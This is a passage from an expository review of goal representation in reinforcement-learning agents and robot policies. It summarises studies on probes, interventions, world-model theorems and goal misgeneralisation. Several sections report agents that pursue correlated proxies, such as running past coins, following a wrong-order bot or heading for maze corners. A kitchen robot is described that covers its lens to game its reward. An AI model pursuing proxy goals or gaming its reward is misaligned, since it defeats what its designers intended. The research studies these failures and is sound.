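Newer policies perform much better under changes that shouldn't matter. LIBERO-Plus also varies the camera position, the robot's starting pose, wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports overall success rates of 84.6% for π0.5 and 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, two widely used VLAs. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) made policies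 less sensitive to new backgrounds by adding a component that picks out the relevant object and suppresses the rest of the image.

However, all seven of these changes leave the task the same, so a policy that ignored the instruction would pass every test that only rewords it. Failing such a test doesn't prove that a policy understands the instruction either, because Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, attribute sensitivity to paraphrase to overfitting on particular phrases. Tests of understanding are more informative when they change what the robot is supposed to do and check whether its movements change to match.

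*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) comes closer to this with π0.5 and another recent model, GR00T N1.7. Both reacted strongly to an empty instruction and most strongly to words for directions, so their movements depend on language. But they reacted comparatively little to instructions that named objects not in the scene. A robot that used the word "cup" to find a cup should behave quite differently when no cup is there. The words seem to affect where these robots move more reliably than which object they look for.

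### What pretraining supplies

Rosenschein and Kaelbling could not compile a description of an object into a circuit that recognised it. Pretrained models have made such a description unnecessary for many everyday objects. When a person types "put the cup in the sink", a network that learned from captions connects the word "cup" to the pixels without anyone having to define a cup, and does so well enough for a robot to learn from the resulting rewards.

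The correspondence between sensed features and the goal's features still exists, but it is now in a model's weights, and nobody has specified it. With a reward machine, a designer can see which proposition changed the reward. Li and colleagues kept some of this transparency when they used GPT-4o as a labeller, because a person can check each answer about a cell's colour. A single score for a whole video doesn't show whether the score depended on the right drawer, any drawer or just the pulling motion. Mollo and Millière's account of vector grounding relies on a model's training history, but that history doesn't settle the question either if the training videos rarely contained a second drawer.

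So pretraining solves much of the practical problem of recognising common things in ordinary images, but the distinctions that a particular goal depends on still need separate evidence. Luo and colleagues show that gathering this evidence can take relatively few attempts. Before any training, someone labels a few hundred of the robot's attempts as successes, wrong-object failures or other failures, and compares the reward model's average scores for each group. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. This rule was right in all nine cases they tried, and it took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

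The person applying this check has to realise that the wrong drawer could be mistaken for the right one, and then decide for each video which drawer the robot opened, though they don't have to write a general rule for recognising drawers.

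## What trained agents represent internally

A reward model's scores can show that it confuses two drawers, but not what the trained robot's own network represents. A robot that reliably puts cups in the sink must have an internal state good enough for choosing the right movements, but that state might not include anything that corresponds to "cup".

### What an agent can ignore

A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns each state to an abstract state, and the agent treats all states assigned to the same one alike. In one of Abel's examples, a robot has to reach the exit at the far end of a hallway N squares wide and M squares long. It needs to know how far along the hallway it is but not how far to the left or right, so M abstract states can replace N × M positions.

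Abel evaluates an abstraction by its value loss, the difference in return between the best policy overall and the best policy that uses only abstract states. An agent can't learn a policy that its abstract states can't express, but even when the value loss is small, it may not learn a good one.

In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compare five kinds of abstraction. They use Q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

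| What the abstraction preserves | When two states can share an abstract state | Is the best plan always optimal in the real environment? |
|---|---|---|
| The one-step model (bisimulation) | Each action gives the same expected reward and the same probability of reaching each abstract state | Yes |
| The values of all policies | Each action has the same value under every policy | Yes |
| The optimal values | Each action has the same Q\* | Yes |
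| The best action and its value | The best action and its Q\* are the same | Yes |
| The best action only | The best action is the same | No |

Preserving only the best action can go wrong, as it did in Whitehead and Ballard's corridor, where the agent confused two positions that had the same best action but different values.

In an example from Walsh and colleagues, each state consists of X and Y coordinates, a colour and a counter. All three abstractions drop the counter. The one that preserves all the optimal values keeps X, Y and the colour, because an action that never helps has a larger penalty for some colours than for others. The one that preserves only the best action and its value keeps X and Y. The one that preserves only the best action keeps X, and planning with X alone gives a worse policy.

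### Two features, one policy

Suppose a kitchen robot receives one object at a time and either puts it in the sink or leaves it on the table. Its reward is 1 for putting a cup in the sink, −1 for putting a bowl in the sink and 0 for leaving the object on the table. Its choice doesn't affect which object comes next. The cups are all white and the bowls are all brown.

| Object | Cup-shaped? | White? | Reward for the sink | Reward for leaving it | Best action |
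|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cup | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | Sink |
| Brown bowl | No | No | −1 | 0 | Leave it |

A robot that represents only shape and a robot that represents only colour have the same optimal policy. The two features also give the same bisimulation, because they divide the objects into the same two groups. An abstraction specifies only which states the agent treats alike, so the theory doesn't determine whether the groups are based on shape or colour.

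The difference appears when the owner buys brown cups, so that, say, half the objects are white cups, a quarter are brown cups and a quarter are brown bowls. The robot that represents shape can earn 0.75 per object on average. The robot that represents colour can earn only 0.5, however it treats the brown objects, because it can't tell the cups from the bowls. If it puts them all in the sink, it loses as much from the bowls as it earns from the cups.

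So a representation can be enough for high reward in every state the agent has met without containing the goal's concept. To contain the concept of a cup, it would also have to distinguish cups from other things in states the agent hasn't met. If the designer had included brown cups in the list of states from the start, colour would not have counted as a bisimulation.

### Models that leave things out

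Some agents learn a model of the environment and plan with it, and these models can leave things out too. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes judging a model only by the calculations the agent will use it for. The relevant calculation is the Bellman update. It takes an estimate v of how good each next state is, and returns an estimate for the current state under a policy π:

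(B_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and set of functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose the robot releases a cup over the sink and the cup is equally likely to land in the left or right half, but the robot's model predicts that it always lands in the left half. If v is 1 for both halves, the expected value of v after release is 1 both under the model and in reality, so the error is harmless. If the owner wants the cup in the left half and v is 0 for the right, the model still gives 1, but the true expected value is 0.5.

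*Deciding What to Model* (2022) cites a proof that only the true model qualifies when value equivalence is required for every policy and every function. Requiring it for fewer policies and functions can allow more models to qualify, which can help an agent with limited capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) cites results in which models trained for value equivalence ignored aspects of the environment unrelated to the task and could outperform conventionally trained models of the same capacity.

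### States that come from goals

In all of this, the true states come first and the agent then merges some of them. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, start from the goal instead. Like Bowling and colleagues, they define a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories. Distributions that are equally good for the goal belong to the same "telic" state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. If ~_g means "equally good for goal g", and Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over histories, the telic states are the groups in

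S_g = Δ(H) / ~_g.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of walking to a park. If you only want to get there, all routes that reach the park belong to one state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass your favourite café and those that don't become two states. The underlying idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. Different objects count as cups for a thirsty person because that person can drink from them. Agre's theory had left open whether a bowl counts as a cup, and on this view the answer depends on what the cup is for.

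Amir, Niv and Langdon applied their framework to data from rats. Each rat smelled an odour and then poked its nose into a left or right well to get sugar water. One odour meant that only the left well would pay out, another meant only the right, and a third meant either. In each block of trials, one well delivered its liquid sooner or delivered more of it. The researchers assumed that a rat's goal could be written as a score for its history h:

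g(h) = β₁(big − small amounts) + β₂(short − long delays) + β₃(right − left pokes),

where each bracket is a difference between two counts. Under equal weights for amount and delay and none for side, a big drink and a short wait raise the score equally. The two experiences therefore lead to the same telic state.

For each rat, the researchers chose the weights that gave the highest average score per trial, with β₁² + β₂² + β₃² fixed at 1. The best weights are proportional to the rat's average differences. If those differences were 0.3 per trial for amount (big minus small), 0.4 for delay (short minus long) and 0 for side, the weights would be 0.6, 0.8 and 0. This method finds a best-fitting goal even for an animal that chooses at random, so the researchers compared the rats with simulated animals that smelled the same odours but chose sides randomly. The real rats had significantly larger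 weights for amount and delay, but not for side. Their scores under the fitted weights were also significantly higher (p < 0.0001), and this advantage disappeared with random weights.

The result is good evidence that the rats wanted more liquid sooner, but much weaker evidence that their brains group experiences into telic states, because the researchers chose the three features and analysed only behaviour. The framework also takes the animal's observations and actions as given. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon argue that animals have no ground-truth state representation for a theory to start from, but accept that assuming one may be useful for designing artificial systems with well-defined tasks. A kitchen robot's owner usually has a goal that concerns a real cup, and groups of histories, like rewards based on histories, can't always distinguish a real cup from a photograph of one.

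### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, people use the term "world model" for many different things. Richens and colleagues mean a close approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

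- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the full state, and its history and its goal together determine its next action.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state, then make sure the next state is that one", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
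- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. An observer can then calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a cup released over the sink lands upright with probability 0.8, and δ is 0.1. The estimate is within 0.06 of that probability if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and within 0.02 if it can handle goals of depth 1,001.

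To get the estimate, the observer gives the agent goals with two incompatible alternatives and watches which one it attempts. For example, the robot could turn left and then release the cup ten times with at most k upright landings, or turn right and then do the same with more than k. With k = 7, the first alternative has a 0.32 probability of success, so an optimal robot turns right. With k = 8, the probability is 0.62, so the robot turns left. From the switch at k = 8, the observer can infer that the cup lands upright with a probability of about 0.8, without looking inside the robot.

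A second theorem shows that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the result of its next action. Some optimal policies for these goals are compatible with any transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but the average error still fell as they learned to handle deeper goals.

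This result limits how far Brooks's approach can go. The theorem doesn't apply to robots like Allen because they pursue very few goals, but an agent that reliably achieves long sequences of arbitrary goals must learn how its world works. Richens and colleagues make clear that the theorem doesn't prove the agent uses this knowledge to plan. As in Rosenschein's account of knowledge, the agent need not store the information in any readable form.

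The theorem also can't show whether the network has an internal feature that is on in exactly the states where, for example, the cup is in the sink. It starts from a list of states and treats "the cup is in the sink" only as a set of those states. It can't show how an agent with a camera would work out the state either, because it assumes the agent receives the exact state as input.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly and can't observe the full state, provided δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. For the goals used in the proof, only the first action requires knowledge, because the agent has to pick the likelier alternative. After that, an optimal agent can move at random, and it can achieve its goal without knowing that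 it has done so.

That version depends on goals about the true state of the world. Cifuentes points out that if the goals are about observations instead, an agent can be optimal without modeling the underlying world. For example, if every state looks the same, achieving goals about observations doesn't require the agent to learn how the states differ.

The theorem can be reconciled with the theory of telic states because the two concern different ranges of goals. An agent with one goal can merge all the states that are equivalent for that goal, as the hallway robot does. Together, the theorem's goals involve every state and transition, so the agent can't ignore any of them, except perhaps very rare transitions. Requiring a model to be value equivalent for more policies and functions restricts it in a similar way. A household robot falls somewhere between the one-goal agent and the theorem's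 agent, and its training tasks determine which distinctions it needs.

### Probes and interventions

To find out what a network represents, researchers usually look at its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a feature from them. If g is a list of activations, the probe gives each possible answer k a score,

scoreₖ = wₖ · g,

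and chooses the answer with the highest score. Researchers train the weights wₖ on labelled examples, such as images with and without a cup, and then test the probe on new ones. If it succeeds, the feature is decodable from the activations, but the network may not use it.

Interventions test whether an agent uses a feature it represents. Researchers change the activations that represent the feature and check whether the behaviour changes as it would if the feature itself had changed. Suppose the robot from the kitchen with white cups and brown bowls has one unit that detects white things and another that detects cup shapes, but only the white unit affects its movements. Changing the cup-shape unit would then leave its movements the same.

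| Test | White unit | Cup-shape unit |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for "cup" in the usual kitchen | Always right | Always right |
| Switch the unit on or off | The robot changes its action | Nothing happens |
| Probe for "cup" after adding brown cups and white bowls | Often wrong | Always right |

This network represents the goal's concept, but the robot acts on a proxy feature. In the usual kitchen, a probe would find "cup" in both units. An intervention there would identify the unit the robot uses, but researchers might still label it "cup". They need the intervention to find which unit the robot uses, and the unusual objects to see that this unit represents the proxy.

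Richens and colleagues raise two further problems. First, because researchers train the probe on labels they chose, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. Researchers often check for this by training a second probe on the network's raw input and seeing how much worse it does. Second, the reasoning can be circular, because researchers who expect an agent to respond to an edit as though the world had changed may already be assuming that it has a causal model of the world. This matters for someone trying to prove that the agent has such a model, but an edit that reliably redirects an agent is still evidence that the edited activity affects what it does.

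### Predicates inside the XLand agents

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that DeepMind trained on a huge variety of games in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. Each agent received colour images, a reading of the forces on any object it held, and a goal made up of predicates. For example, the options in one goal included putting a black pyramid on the orange floor or near a yellow sphere.

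The researchers recorded activations from 30,000 episodes and clustered them without labels. They checked whether an activation's cluster predicted properties of the situation, and counted a property as represented if the balanced accuracy was at least 0.8. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on cases where the property was present and cases where it was absent, so guessing gives 0.5.

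By this standard, the agents represented whether they were in a rewarding state, which they had to infer from the images and the goal because they never received the reward as an input. The activations also indicated whether the agent was in a rewarding state and had correctly predicted the predicates that made it so. But the researchers found no representation of the goal's full set of predicates, which includes those from options the agent might not be pursuing. They concluded that the agents attended mainly to what mattered for their current option, much as the theory of telic states would predict.

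Besides learning from reward, part of the network had to predict during training whether the predicates relevant to the goal were true, and the simulator supplied the correct answers. The agents therefore did not discover these predicates from reward alone. A designer had specified which world states made each predicate true, and training copied some of that specification into the network. The negative result is less certain than the positive ones, because clustering activations can hide information that a probe trained for a particular predicate would find.

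### Redirecting a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was.

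Researchers tested whether the network used these channels by replacing their activity with activity from a different maze. In each of 200 mazes, they checked whether this changed the network's preferred move at a square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, though the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

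The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent then often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this failed more often for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers didn't find.

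This is strong evidence that part of the network carries a signal for the cheese's position and that the signal influences the agent's movements. But swapping activity between mazes with cheese in different places can't show whether the signal is specific to cheese, because a channel that responded to anything of the same colour could produce the same result.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game. It plays on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes, and its network updates its internal state three times before each move.

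The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board itself. A probe needed only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer, and adding those of the neighbouring squares hardly helped. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions improved during the wait, as if the agent was refining a plan.

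They then edited the agent's plan in 400 levels they had built. In 200, the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and in the other 200, it could push a box along a short or a long route. To try to make the agent choose the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

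| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The control matters because random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely between sets of weights. The 56% success rate for the box's route in the first layer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but the 81% rate in the third layer, against 4% for random edits, is hard to explain unless the agent uses these features. During training, the features became easier to decode at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time to think.

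So reward alone can produce internal features that predict the future and guide action, even though nobody specified them. However, the agent received the board as symbols that already identified each wall, box and target. The study therefore shows what a network can build from the goal's features once it has them, but not how it would learn to recognise a box in a camera image.

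## Agents that pursue a correlated feature instead of the goal

If a proxy feature stops correlating with the goal after training, an agent that follows the proxy may remain just as skilful but achieve the wrong thing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. The paper defines it as a case where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one it was trained on.

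### Following the wrong guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an existing agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated three-dimensional world. The order changes randomly between episodes. The agent gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it observes both. During training, a second bot often visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow this bot and to remember the order once the bot had gone.

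The researchers then paired the agent with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the bot, incurred repeated penalties, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Its observations included the penalties, so it could in principle have worked out that it should stop following the bot.

When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The agent had lost competence. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure in their slides by changing the contrast of an agent's images. It usually does less damage than competently pursuing the wrong feature, because an agent that stands still collects few penalties.

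A wrongly specified reward is also a different problem. The kitchen robot that covers its lens scores very well on its training reward, whereas the agent that follows the wrong bot scores badly.

| Failure | Does the agent still act skilfully? | Score on the training reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of competence | No | Low | The agent gets stuck when its view is upside down |
| Wrongly specified reward | Yes | High | The kitchen robot covers its lens |
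| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | Low | The agent follows a bot that visits the wrong spheres |

Shah and colleagues add to the definition that the agent must still have the capabilities the intended goal requires. They judge this by whether a little further training would get it to do the task. If it lacks those capabilities, they would count the failure as a loss of competence.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

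Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and gets past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns reward. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

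An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin slightly less often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. So the coin influenced both agents' behavior at most weakly.

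Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the percentage of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. Agents went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of their levels had one, and higher percentages helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level even when its training coins were spread over only the last fifth.

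Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a mouse in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with a larger region did better when the cheese was elsewhere in the maze, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers because the corner was by then an unreliable guide to where the cheese was.

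They suggest that an agent is likely to learn a proxy that is simpler or comes up more often than the goal. In a third environment, the agent uses keys to open chests and earns reward only for opening them. Its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

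The proxy can also be part of the object's appearance. In another maze experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result in smaller mazes without dead ends. It also points out that choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer meant the agent to look for lines, since the training mazes fit "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" equally well.

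### When a few exceptions are too few

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examine how many exceptional levels training needs. They compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy, such as reaching the top left corner, and classify levels by whether they can tell the two apart:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is one example. A maze where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese is another, because no policy earns anything there.
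- A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than a chosen amount C. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze, for example, the mouse can go to the corner and stay there.

Let α be the proportion of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger proportion that the agent meets afterwards. Training rarely finds the best policy, so let ε be the allowed shortfall in average return, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training, but afterwards is optimal for the proxy and falls short on the true goal by more than βC.

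Suppose 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and training tolerates a shortfall of 2%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, however long it takes. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there has an average return of

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

The best possible average is 1, so the shortfall is 0.01. This is within the tolerance of 0.02, so training could stop with this policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the mazes the mouse meets later, its average return drops to 0.1.

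The theorem doesn't imply that training will find this policy. Whether it does depends on what the network learns easily. In CoinRun, exceptional levels made a large difference even though they were only 2% of the total.

### Minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is highest. If Λ is a mix of levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret of policy π on that mix, the aim is to find the policy that achieves

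min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ).

Minimax regret works like a game against an adversary who knows the agent's policy and picks the mix of levels. If the mouse's policy is to go to the corner, the adversary picks only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's average regret is 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02, so minimax regret excludes this policy, which ordinary training could accept.

The second theorem generalises this. If the agent can observe which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy with a worst-case regret of at most ε has an average regret of at most ε on every mix of levels the adversary could have picked, including the one the agent meets after training. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the designer doesn't have to know what it is.

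An adversary that looked for low returns instead of high regret might choose mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese and so learns nothing. Regret in such a maze is 0, so an adversary that looks for high regret avoids it.

The method assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare levels that distinguish the goal from the correlated feature, because selecting levels better can't correct the reward itself. Suppose a kitchen robot has learned to put white things in the sink, and a few of its training kitchens contain a white bowl. If the detector that computes the reward also mistakes the bowl for a cup, the robot earns full reward for the bowl. Its measured regret is then 0, so an adversary that selects for high regret won't favor those kitchens. The designer also has to be able to train the robot in such levels, for example in a simulator.

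The guarantee can be much weaker for an agent that sees through a camera, because it doesn't observe the full level. Suppose two kitchens look identical but require opposite actions, and a robot earns 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. If an adversary picks the kitchen, the robot can do no better than choose at random, which gives it a regret of 0.5. Once its regret in all other kitchens is below 0.5, the minimax objective gives it no incentive to improve, even in kitchens where it could act perfectly.

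### How well current methods find the exceptions

Real training programs can only approximate the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two that store levels with high estimated regret and return to them often. One, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels to create similar ones. The researchers compared both programs with domain randomisation, the standard method, which draws levels from a fixed mix. They used three environments: one with cheese in the corner, one where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, and one with keys and chests.

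Domain randomisation learned the true goal only when distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the training levels in the corner mazes and the mazes with keys and chests, and about 1% in the mazes with the dish. In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. ACCEL did well in all three environments at every positive proportion tested, down to 0.001%, when it had the exact value of the best possible return.

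The researchers got that value from programs they wrote to solve each level. For keys and chests, the program compared 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect them. Most tasks have no such program, so a more realistic version of ACCEL estimated the best possible return on a level as the highest return the agent had ever earned there.

With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation on keys and chests. The distinguishing levels have many keys but few chests, so an agent seldom earns a high return there by chance. ACCEL then underestimates the agent's regret and doesn't revisit the levels that would correct it.

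When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. A designer therefore doesn't have to identify the proxy, but does have to let the program vary the feature that separates the proxy from the goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, instead has its agent continue learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin has moved. The agent learns to go for the coin, but this requires access to the new levels before it has to perform in them.

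### Which features an agent learns to pursue

The two theorems don't predict which proxy an agent will learn. Brown and Young studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using agents that see small mazes as colour images. They trained 12 agents, each to reach one object, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

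The tests used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. For each of the 276 possible pairs, Brown and Young put each agent in 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

They first asked whether the agents' choices were coherent enough to summarise with one score V for each object, so that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B))).

If an agent with such scores chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it must choose A over C 88% of the time. Nothing in the 108 agents' training required this consistency, because they had never had to choose between two objects. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs still predicted its preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object, and excludes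 pairs where the agent had hardly any preference.

On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross shape had the strongest effect, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse with the yellow gem. The two studies used different objects, mazes and networks, so neither shows that agents in general prefer shape or colour. Even within Brown and Young's study, an agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red things.

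Agents kept the goals they learned in the first stage of training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses pursued crosses but also still pursued blue things and diamonds. If the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left it with a much weaker preference for the new feature. An agent that already goes to red things can find a red cross without learning much about crosses.

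### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young built a model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training history without looking inside the network. It describes an object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each of four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. The agent's value for the object is

v = φ · Sw.

The ten numbers in w change during training. The table S is the same for all agents and determines how quickly they learn to value each feature and how learning about one feature affects the others. The model assumes that training on an object changes w until the object's value reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. If v_g is the value of the training object φ_g at the start of the stage, the value of any other object φ′ then changes by

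(1/τ − v_g) × (φ′ · Kφ_g) / (φ_g · Kφ_g), where K = SSᵀ.

The fraction measures how similar the two objects are for the purpose of learning. The fitted strengths on the diagonal of K are 8.9 for cross, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. If we ignore effects between features and start all values at 0, each training stage divides the missing value among the object's features in proportion to their strengths. For a red cross, the cross shape gets 8.9/(8.9 + 4.5), or about 0.66 of the value, and red gets 0.34. The table applies the same rule to four training histories, with 1/τ set to 1.

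| Training history | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

In the third row, red already provides 0.56 of the value when training on the red cross begins, so only the remaining 0.44 is split between red and cross. Cross ends up with 0.29 instead of 0.66. In the last row, the second stage doesn't involve blue or diamond, so both keep their values. Even this simplified version reproduces the main patterns in the agents' behaviour.

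Brown and Young tested the full model on training histories they had not used to fit it. They measured the error as the average divergence between predicted and observed choices, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Error on new training histories |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |

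So earlier training matters, but knowing the order of the stages improves the predictions only a little. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than chance. The evidence comes from one type of network, one training algorithm and very simple mazes, with a single training run for each history. Brown and Young also chose the list of colours and shapes themselves, and such a list would be much harder to write for an agent in a real kitchen.

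### Whether the agent has the goal we describe

Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they count an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if we can view the agent as pursuing that goal well. The network doesn't need to represent the goal, and several goals can fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, could be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level.

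Langosco and colleagues tested which of these two descriptions was better by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" was the better description. A description of an agent's goal can therefore be wrong even if it fits everything the agent has done so far.

The same experiment showed that different parts of one agent can favour different proxies. The training algorithm uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. But the actor kept moving the agent right.

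Langosco and colleagues also tried a statistical test of whether a path is goal-directed. It compares how likely the path would be for an agent pursuing one of a list of goals and for a device following a fixed rule about what is in front of it. They applied the test to paths they had constructed on a grid. It gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, and 7% for a memorised route that failed from a new starting point. The test requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

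A trained agent already has dispositions to act in situations it hasn't met. Its network's weights don't change after training, so they determined that the agent would usually choose the yellow gem before anyone offered it one. How the kitchen robot would treat a white bowl was likewise settled before anybody bought the bowl. Calling these dispositions a goal summarises them, and some summaries are better than others. Brown and Young's scores reduce an agent's choices between 276 pairs of objects to 24 numbers and still predict most new choices, so they are a good summary for those mazes. The scores don't show which internal signals produce the choices. Mini and colleagues' interventions partly showed this for a maze agent.

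### Whether a more exact reward would have helped

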